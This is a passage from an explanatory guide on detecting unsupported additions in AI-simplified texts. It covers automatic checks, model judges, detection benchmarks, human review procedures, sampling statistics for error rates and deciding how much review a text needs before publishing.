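| Some exports may be missing | Some exports may be incomplete | No | Nothing |
| The firm will re-run them | None | No | "we will" |
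| It will do so by tomorrow | None | No | "tomorrow" |

The rules catch four of the six unsupported claims. They miss the added cause, since the rewrite doesn't contain "because" or any similar phrase. The firm could fix this by adding common causes, such as "database", "server" and "network", to the list. No obvious rule would catch the change from "incomplete" to "missing".

The entailment test should find all six, but two are difficult. "Fixed" is close in meaning to "applied a mitigation", so a model might label it as entailed. The rewrite mentions the missing exports only in passing, as something the firm will re-run, so a program that splits the text into claims could easily overlook them.

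In the reverse test, three parts of the engineers' text have no support in the rewrite: the times, the statement that exports may be incomplete, and the continued monitoring. A reviewer with both lists could see that the rewrite has lost the information customers need and added several statements the firm may regret.

### Definitions and a second reference source

A definition that isn't in the source text fails the entailment test, just as an invented promise does. A check that uses only the source text will therefore flag the explanation of whiplash and every similar sentence, and these sentences can make up a large share of a medical summary.

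PlainQAFact, the program that You and Guo built, deals with this by giving explanations a second source. It uses question answering instead of an entailment model:

1. A classifier labels each sentence as either a simplification of the abstract or an explanation.
2. For explanations, the program retrieves related passages from medical textbooks and from StatPearls, a clinical reference work.
3. A language model picks key phrases from the sentence, such as "bronchodilator".
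4. Another model writes questions to which these phrases are the answers, and a filter removes questions that the summary itself can't answer.
5. A further model answers each remaining question from the abstract or, for explanations, from the abstract and the retrieved passages.
6. The program compares the two answers. The closer they are, the higher the sentence scores.

For example, a rewrite might explain that a bronchodilator is a drug that opens the airways. The program could turn this into the question "What kind of drug opens the airways?" The answer is in a textbook but not in an abstract that never uses the word "bronchodilator".

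You and Guo measured how well the scores separated correct summaries from incorrect ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct text gets a better score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For summaries made up only of explanations, the AUROC was 0.73 with the abstract alone and 0.81 with the abstract and both reference works. For simplified sentences, it was 0.95 with the abstract alone. Looking up reference material for every sentence made the program slightly worse overall (0.93 instead of 0.96), so it helps to sort the sentences first.

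These figures probably overstate how well the program works. To make the incorrect summaries, You and Guo had GPT-4o falsify every sentence, and a summary in which everything is wrong is much easier to spot than one with a single addition. On a different set of summaries, written by seven language models, PlainQAFact scored only 0.66, while QuestEval, an older question-answering program, scored 0.86. You and Guo blame the labels in that set, which they consider incomplete, and only 33 of its summaries counted as incorrect. The result is therefore uncertain, but this set is the closest to what a publisher would want to check.

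Question answering is particularly weak at catching lost hedges. "Which exports may be incomplete?" and "Which exports are incomplete?" have the same answer, so the check can miss a lost "may". Some sentences also produce no usable question, and the program can retrieve a passage unrelated to the sentence.

A publisher can use the list of approved definitions from the last section as the second source instead of medical textbooks, as long as the list supports only definitions and general background. Claims about the case at hand should still need support in the source text. Internal notes must never be a reference source, because the check would then find support for "a database overload" in the engineer's note and approve the disclosure.

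### Classifiers trained on labelled errors

Researchers can train a classifier on examples of the errors they want to find instead of relying on a general entailment model. People label pairs of source and rewritten sentences, and the trained classifier estimates the probability of an error in each new pair. It can learn error patterns specific to simplification, but it will probably be poor at detecting errors that were rare in its training examples.

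Devaraj and colleagues trained a classifier to detect insertions, using about 1,000 labelled pairs of source and simplified text. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 88 out of 100 for sentences without an insertion, 37 for minor insertions and 30 for major ones. It was therefore poor at finding the errors that matter most.

One reason was a lack of examples, since only 40 of the training pairs contained a major insertion. To make more, the researchers removed phrases from sentences, then used each shortened sentence as the source and the full one as a rewrite with an insertion. This helped considerably, but an author chose the inserted words for that sentence, and what a model adds may look different.

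### The SimpleText detection tasks

The largest tests of these methods on simplified texts come from SimpleText. The 2024 submissions contained many spurious sentences, and the organisers drew on them for a task in 2025. Teams labelled more than 3,300 sentences as spurious or sound, once with the source text and once without it.

The scores are high, but two features of the task make them much less impressive. The best F1, now on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.95 without the source and 0.99 with it. Vendeville and colleagues conclude that programs can detect such content with high accuracy even without the source text.

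The first is the organisers' labelling, which counted a sentence as spurious if more than 10% of its words had no match in the source text. By exact match, between 40% and 75% of the words in each of the faithful export notice's three sentences are new, so all three would count as spurious. The labels therefore often mark ordinary paraphrase as an error.

As a result, about 90% of the test sentences were spurious. A program that flags every sentence has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.95. That equals the best result without the source, and a submission that flagged nearly every sentence shared first place.

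AUROC doesn't reward this strategy. The table compares both measures for several methods. The first row is a calculation, and the last two show the submissions with the highest AUROC in each setting.

| Method | F1 without source | AUROC without source | F1 with source | AUROC with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| DS@GT, trained classifier | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
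| DS@GT, entailment score | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| DS@GT, model judge (Llama 3.3) | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| DS@GT, all methods combined | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| UBO, model judge (GPT-4o) | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| DUTH, trained classifier | 0.86 | 0.70 | – | 0.69 |
| SINAI, rules and Llama | – | – | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Without the source, no submission scored above 0.70. The DS@GT classifier reached an F1 of 0.95 by flagging almost all the unsound sentences and about two thirds of the sound ones. Teams submitted only yes-or-no labels, and for such labels AUROC is the average of the recall and the share of sound sentences that pass. The classifier had a recall of 0.97 and an AUROC of 0.64, so it can have passed only about 31% of the sound sentences.

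With the source, the best AUROC rose to 0.98. This is a real improvement, but the labels depend on matching words, so a program can learn to reproduce them by comparing words and may still be unable to tell an invented cause from a good paraphrase. The same problem may make the entailment score look worse than it is. If the entailment check correctly accepts "high blood pressure" for "hypertension", the task can count that as a missed error. The 2025 results therefore can't show whether entailment is a good check on simplifications.

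In a second task in 2025, teams had to identify the types of error in sentences that human annotators had labelled with the 14 types from the first section. The best F1 was 0.76 for sentences without errors but only 0.30 for information errors, the group that includes hallucinations. The best programs were trained on artificial errors, which may have lowered their scores. The annotators had also hardly agreed about information errors, so no program could have matched those labels reliably.

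Avoiding hallucination was again a task in 2026, according to CLEF's *SimpleText* page. This time the texts were medical and most sentences were sound, which is closer to what a publisher would see. The errors were of five types, including leaked instructions, repetition and "ungrounded injection". Condrey, who took part, reports that the University of Southern Maine's AIIR Lab had the best document-level F1, 0.82, and that his own was 0.81. The AIIR Lab named the type of error correctly 83% of the time and Condrey 80%, though the many sound sentences made part of that easy.

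Condrey's main system was an entailment model that he trained further on 350,000 labelled pairs, each made up of a sentence from a rewrite and the most relevant sentence from its source. Its F1 was 0.92 on the development data, which he used while building the system, and 11 points lower on the test. A simpler system based on features such as word overlap fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Publishers can expect a similar drop when they use a vendor's checker on their own texts.

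He also found that errors tend to come near the end of a text and to continue once they have begun. His simpler system therefore used each sentence's position and the number of new words in the sentences around it. For the same reason, a reviewer can read on from any flagged sentence to the end of the section.

### Model judges

A model judge can combine several of these checks in one request. A sensible procedure is to give it the source text and a numbered list of the claims in the rewrite, and have it copy the supporting source passage for each claim before giving a verdict. An ordinary program then checks that each copied passage occurs in the source, and treats any claim without such a passage as unsupported.

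A judge can accept paraphrases and may detect an implied promise that has no "we will" in it. But it is a language model with general knowledge, so it may approve a true detail that the source doesn't contain, such as the year 2016 in the election summary. Its verdicts can also change from one run to the next. In tests by You and Guo, GPT-4o separated correct from falsified summaries almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but the standard deviation over five runs was 0.06, and on model-written summaries it was 0.17. For an important text, it helps to run the judge several times and review any claim it rejects even once.

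Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, tested whether judges can also name the type of error. They started with correct summaries of news and encyclopedia articles and had a language model plant one known error in each copy. Several of the planted errors are familiar from simplification:

- Adding plausible outside information that the document doesn't contain
- Turning a forecast into a fact, as when "The company forecast growth" becomes "The company grew"
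- Replacing a precise term with a broader one, as when "net revenue attributable to the parent company" becomes "net revenue"
- Reversing the order of two events, or of a cause and its effect

They then trained two small models on such examples. For each sentence, the trained checker gives the evidence, the type of error, a reason and a correction. The table shows how often each model gave the right answer on 519 test summaries. Forecasts are part of a larger category of errors about what happened.

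| Checker | Outside information | Wrong action, or forecast as fact | Reversed order or cause | Correct summary accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 80% | 3% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 61% | 64% | 17% | 41% |
| o3 | 82% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Trained checker (Llama) | 100% | 95% | 87% | 89% |
| Trained checker (Qwen) | 97% | 94% | 89% | 88% |

An answer with the wrong type counted as a failure, so GPT-5 may have detected some of the additions it appears to have missed. More worryingly, it flagged 59% of the correct summaries as faulty. Adding an example to the prompt raised GPT-4o's detection of outside information to 95% but lowered GPT-5's to 47%, so a better general model is not necessarily a better judge. Newer models have since replaced all three general models in the table, so publishers need to test whichever judge they plan to use.

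The trained checkers had an advantage because they had learned from errors planted the same way as those in the test. On an older set of summaries with human labels, the Qwen checker scored 77.2% and GPT-5 76.5%, in a version of the test that did not depend on exact types. On six other sets, GPT-5 was slightly ahead, at 85.9 against 83.7. Running the 519-summary test cost about $4 with either trained checker and about $24 with GPT-5.

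Bai and colleagues note that the language models that built the data had trouble telling missing facts from legitimate simplification. A checker trained on such data may have the same trouble, and would then flag good simplifications or accept bad ones.

A publisher can easily test any check by planting errors in approved rewrites. For example, an editor could take 20 rewrites and add an invented cause to some, a promise to others and a wrong date to a few more, then remove a hedge from the rest. Running the check on both the altered and the approved versions shows how many errors it catches and how often it raises a false alarm. Real errors will probably be harder to find than planted ones, so the share it catches is best treated as an upper limit.

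### How many alarms are real

How useful an alarm is depends on both the quality of the check and how common additions are. Suppose a publisher has 1,000 rewritten sentences, 50 of which contain an unsupported addition. The check catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound sentence | 95 | 855 | 950 |
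| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged sentences contain an addition, a precision of 30%. A reviewer who reads only the flagged sentences has 135 to check instead of 1,000, but will miss the other ten additions, which are among the 865 unflagged sentences. Vendeville and colleagues suggest a similar approach for evaluating simplification systems, in which a program filters out clean sentences and people judge a sample of the rest. That makes sense for estimating error rates, but a publisher is also responsible for the errors the filter misses.

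The same check would have much higher precision on the SimpleText data from 2025. If 900 of the 1,000 sentences were spurious, it would flag 720 of them and only 10 sound ones, for a precision of 99%. If a very good model made only five additions in 1,000 sentences, the check would find four and raise about 100 false alarms, for a precision of 4%. As models improve, most flags from the same check will be false alarms, and reviewers may start to dismiss them without looking.

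Lowering the alarm threshold finds more additions but requires more reading. If it raised recall to 90% and false alarms to 25%, the check would flag about 283 sentences in the original example. The reviewer would have to read nearly 150 more sentences to find five more additions. That would be a poor use of time if all five were loose definitions, but not if one was a promise of a refund. A publisher can therefore set a low threshold for sentences about money, deadlines or treatment, and a higher one for everything else.

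## Human review and the decision to publish

A machine check produces a list of suspicious sentences. A human reviewer must then decide which of them contain real errors, look for errors the check missed, and approve the text or hold it back.

### Who can find an addition

The intended reader usually can't, because a plausible deadline looks the same whether or not the source text contains it.

People can miss a change even when they know what a text should say. In one experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), an AI assistant was told to write a cancellation letter but wrote one asking for a suspension. Three quarters of the people who received this letter sent it. Some senders may have decided they preferred a suspension, but 11 still gave cancellation as their final intention.

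Reviewers can miss errors in a simplified text even when they have the original beside it. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) showed 20 people doctors' notes beside GPT-4 summaries that contained real errors, then asked questions they could answer only by noticing where the two texts disagreed. They got 12.5% right. When software linked each phrase of the summary to the matching passage in the notes, they got 70% right and took 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9. They were about equally confident with and without the links, so people who missed an error didn't seem to suspect it. The questions were deliberately tricky, so 12.5% is probably too low for ordinary reading. But most of the participants sat on a patient advisory council, and many people who need a simplified text would find the original much harder than they did.

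A reviewer therefore needs both texts and enough knowledge of the subject to understand the original. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary of a simulated patient record said that the doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes medicine because of "worsening control". This is a common reason, and a doctor without the record would probably have accepted it. The reviewer checked the record and found that the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one. The blood test that could have shown worsening control had not been done yet, which a reviewer without medical training might have overlooked.

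### How well reviewers do

Qualified reviewers also miss many errors. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained significant errors. One draft misspelled a medicine and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two did not identify emergencies: a possible blood clot, and a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child, which the draft treated as a stomach bug.

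Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. On average, doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors (seven to nine people) sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least four others must therefore have edited each faulty draft but left the error in, so an edit doesn't prove that someone checked the draft.

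These errors were mostly wrong or missing advice rather than unsupported additions, and the doctors were not comparing a rewrite with its source. The share of faulty drafts was also high. A better model would make fewer errors, but reviewers might catch an even smaller share of them, because a long run of good drafts makes people less watchful. Biro and colleagues suspect that good drafts made the doctors less watchful even in their short test. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy.

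Experienced reviewers can also be misled by a model's output, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. This is a good reason to list the fixed items (numbers, conditions, hedges and so on) before anyone sees the rewrite, so that the model's version can't influence the list.

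### Checking from memory

Checking a rewrite from memory is risky, even for a reviewer who was there, such as the surgeon or the engineer who dealt with the fault. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) show why in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*. People watched an animated video in which a car approaches a junction and hits a pedestrian. One or two days later they read an AI-generated summary of the video and then took a memory test. The key test question was whether the junction had a stop sign or a yield sign.

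Among participants who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% answered correctly, compared with only 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong sign, which is worse than guessing between two options. Participants remembered other details well, so many had apparently replaced what they saw with what they read. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) adds that the effect was the same whether researchers told participants the summary came from AI or from a person.

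The summaries described videos and were not simplifications of a text. The researchers had also edited the wrong sign into them (SmarterArticles, *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory*, 2026), so the experiment doesn't show how often a model's own errors would have this effect. But a rewrite containing "the lymph nodes were enlarged" could plausibly affect a surgeon's memory in the same way, and she would then approve the sentence in good faith.

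In a related experiment, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026, *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report. Errors in the report impaired people's memory of the incident. Looking for errors largely reduced the damage, as did watching the police camera footage. This suggests asking reviewers of a simplified text to find errors in it, rather than asking them whether it looks all right, and having them check it against the written source.

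### A review procedure

The review takes four passes:

1. Read the rewrite on its own and mark every statement that a reader could act on, such as a date, an instruction, a reassurance or a promise.
2. Find each marked statement in the source text and note the number of the sentence that supports it.
3. Compare the hedges, conditions and commitments in the two texts one by one, including those in sentences that passed the second step.
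4. Read the source text from beginning to end and look for anything the reader needs that the rewrite has lost.

The reviewer reads the rewrite first because someone who has just read the source knows what a vague sentence is supposed to mean and may not notice that it says something else. However, the memory experiments suggest that reading the rewrite first could affect how she reads the source. Noting a sentence number for each statement should limit this effect, but the choice of order is based on judgement, not evidence.

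For each addition, the reviewer can then delete it, confirm it and cite the source, or keep it and label it as an explanation. Deletion is safest if she is in doubt. The other two options exist because some additions are useful, and comparing the simplified text with the original can't show which ones are. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) argues that human summarizers more often add outside material on purpose, to give context, while models more often make it up.

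Here is a constructed example. A housing office writes to a tenant:

> We have recorded your report of penetrating damp. A surveyor may inspect the property. Do not remove wall coverings before any inspection, and ensure access to all rooms. Contact Repairs if the condition deteriorates.

The model returns:

> We have your report of penetrating damp (water getting in from outside). A surveyor will visit within two weeks. Please don't take off any wallpaper before then. Damp can make asthma worse, so call Repairs if it spreads.

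| In the rewrite | In the source text | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "water getting in from outside" | No definition | Check it in a reference work and keep it as an explanation |
| "will visit" | "may inspect" | Restore the hedge |
| "within two weeks" | No date | Delete it, unless someone with authority approves it |
| "Damp can make asthma worse" | Nothing about health | Confirm it with a health authority and name the source, or delete it |
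| "if it spreads" | "if the condition deteriorates" | Change to "if it gets worse" |
| Nothing about access | "ensure access to all rooms" | Put it back |

The fifth row is easy to miss. If the damp patch stays the same size but starts to drip, a tenant who follows the rewrite has no reason to call. The missing request for access turns up only in the fourth pass. Without that request, the surveyor could make a wasted trip.

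A hospital in Brescia, Italy, is now trying a similar procedure on simplified discharge documents. Pelizzari, Savardi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, plan to include 200 patients and began collecting data in May 2026. The treating physician classifies each document as suitable, suitable with minor corrections, or not suitable, and makes any corrections before the patient receives it. The hospital withholds any document classified as not suitable, however small the fault. Patients also receive the original report, which remains the only legally valid one.

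The physician's form has separate entries for hallucinations, omissions and contradictions, and includes a question about whether a fault came from the source documents. That question is worth copying, because changing the prompt won't correct a mistake in the source.

### Who may approve a commitment

A reviewer can't confirm a new promise by looking it up, as she could a fact. If a rewrite adds a promise of a visit within two weeks, someone has to decide whether the housing office will make that promise. That person should have the authority to commit the office and know whether it can keep the promise. For a visit, this is probably the manager who schedules the surveyors. For a refund, it is whoever controls the budget, and for a statement about legal rights or blame, it is a lawyer.

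An editor or a support worker shouldn't approve a promise just because it sounds reasonable, and a model judge can't approve one at all. The file should record who approved the promise and when, because the organisation may have to honour what it publishes, as Air Canada did. If no approval arrives in time, the reviewer should delete the promise so that the reader gets exactly what the source text offered.

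Restoring a promise that the rewrite has dropped or weakened needs no new approval, because the organisation has already made it.

### Judging the whole process from a sample

Reviewing one text shows whether that text is sound, but not how often the whole process lets a serious addition through. To find that out, a publisher can have fresh reviewers thoroughly check a random sample of finished texts.

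The first step is to define which additions are "serious". A Japanese hospital that used AI to help write discharge summaries counted an error as major if it affected diagnosis or management (*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*). Ten of the 19 hallucinations were major, including five of the six outright fabrications. For other kinds of text, an addition could count as serious if it might change what the reader does about money, health, rights or a deadline.

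Suppose the sample contains no serious additions. The true rate could still be above zero, and the question is how far above. If a share *p* of all texts has a serious addition, the chance that *n* independent texts all lack one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. Dividing 3 by the number of texts gives a good approximation of its result.

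| Texts checked, with no serious additions | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Finding no serious additions in a sample of 300 texts is much better evidence than finding none in 30, but an office that sends 20,000 letters a year could still be sending up to 200 (1%) with a serious addition. If the 300 texts contain one serious addition, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

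The formula assumes that the reviewers find every serious addition. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that when a study reports no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If reviewers catch a third of the errors, as the doctors in the simulation did, the limit is about 3% for 300 clean texts and nearly 29% for 30. A publisher can estimate the share its reviewers catch by planting a few errors in the sampled texts and removing them afterwards.

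The texts must also be independent of one another. Ten letters based on the same template will tend to share the same faults, so they provide less information than ten unrelated letters. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, which deals with the same problem in herds of animals, gives a correction called the design effect:

*D* = 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ

Here *b* is the number of texts from each group, and ρ measures how alike the texts within a group are, usually from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). Dividing the sample size by *D* gives the equivalent number of independent texts. With ten letters from each of 30 templates and a ρ of 0.1, *D* is 1.9, so the 300 letters are equivalent to about 158 independent ones and the limit is 1.9%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to only 30.

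In Brescia, clinical experts who took no part in the original validation will review a sample of the documents when about 30%, 60% and 100% of them are complete. Pelizzari and colleagues have not set an error rate at which they would stop, because no benchmark exists for such a system. A publisher with a routine process would do better to set a limit in advance, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. The publisher also needs to check a new sample after any change of model, instruction or type of text, because the old sample was produced by a different process.

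### When to publish

How much checking a text needs depends on how much harm an error could do. The boundaries below are judgements, and each publisher will have to adapt them.

| Worst plausible result of an error | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Brief confusion | A page about the history of a park | Publish after machine checks, and sample regularly |
| Wasted time or a small loss | Instructions for joining a library | One reviewer |
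| Harm to health, or loss of income, a home or a legal right | Discharge instructions or a decision on benefits | Two reviewers |
| Severe harm, with nobody qualified to check the text in time | An urgent change to a medicine's dose | Don't use a model |

The first column refers to the worst thing a model might plausibly add, which can be much worse than anything in the source text. An outage notice may need more than one reviewer, even if one seems enough, because a model could add a false "No data was lost", which could be expensive.

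Publishing after machine checks alone makes sense only if serious additions were rare in an earlier sample of drafts that passed those checks without human correction. The publisher also needs a rule for flagged sentences. The simplest is to use the original wording until someone can review them.

Two reviewers can still miss many errors. If each independently catches a third of them, together they catch 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%. They will probably overlook many of the same errors, so the figure would be lower in practice. It helps if the reviewers have different expertise and the second doesn't see the first one's marks until she has finished her own. One can be a subject expert who follows the four passes, while the other knows the readers and asks what they would do after reading each sentence. The American organisation that simplifies bills and ballot measures similarly divides the work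 between policy and accessibility.

A model is also the wrong tool when the exact wording has legal force, as in a contract clause or a court order. The publisher can explain such a text in a separate document, but the explanation shouldn't replace the original. Using a model makes little sense if checking its draft takes longer than writing a new text.

### Weighing the cost of review

Careful review is slow. In Kambhamettu and colleagues' study, medical experts took 10 to 25 minutes to validate a summary of about 150 words against a source of about 300 words, though that time included checking the links between the two. At that pace, checking 300 summaries would take 50 to 125 hours.

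Results with AI-drafted replies to patients are not encouraging either. In the hospital pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Many felt that the drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent. An analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations, reported in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work. Simplification may need less editing because the model only has to reword a source text that already contains the answer.

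Leaving a text as it is also has risks. Pelizzari and colleagues cite research that found most patients fail to understand at least one critical element of their discharge report, particularly about medicines or when to seek help. Other studies link hard-to-read reports with trouble following treatment, more complications and avoidable returns to hospital. In Italy, a survey found inadequate health literacy in 23% of adults and problematic health literacy in another 35%. People who took the German comprehension test did much better with checked simplifications than with the original reports.

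If a publisher rejects every rewrite that might add something, readers are left with the harder original, which they will probably misunderstand more often than they would be misled by an addition. In a general leaflet, the difficult wording usually does more harm, but when the text gives a dose or a legal deadline, one invented detail can outweigh the benefit of clearer wording.

Review time per reader also varies widely. Twenty-five minutes spent on a leaflet for 5,000 people comes to less than a third of a second each, while a personal letter takes the full 25 minutes for one reader. It makes sense to begin with leaflets, templates and standard paragraphs, because people can review them once and reuse them. Ordinary software can then fill in the name, date and amount, so the model doesn't write each letter anew and can't add something different each time. For personal letters that nobody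 has time to review, the office can send the original with a list of approved definitions and the phone number of someone who can explain it.
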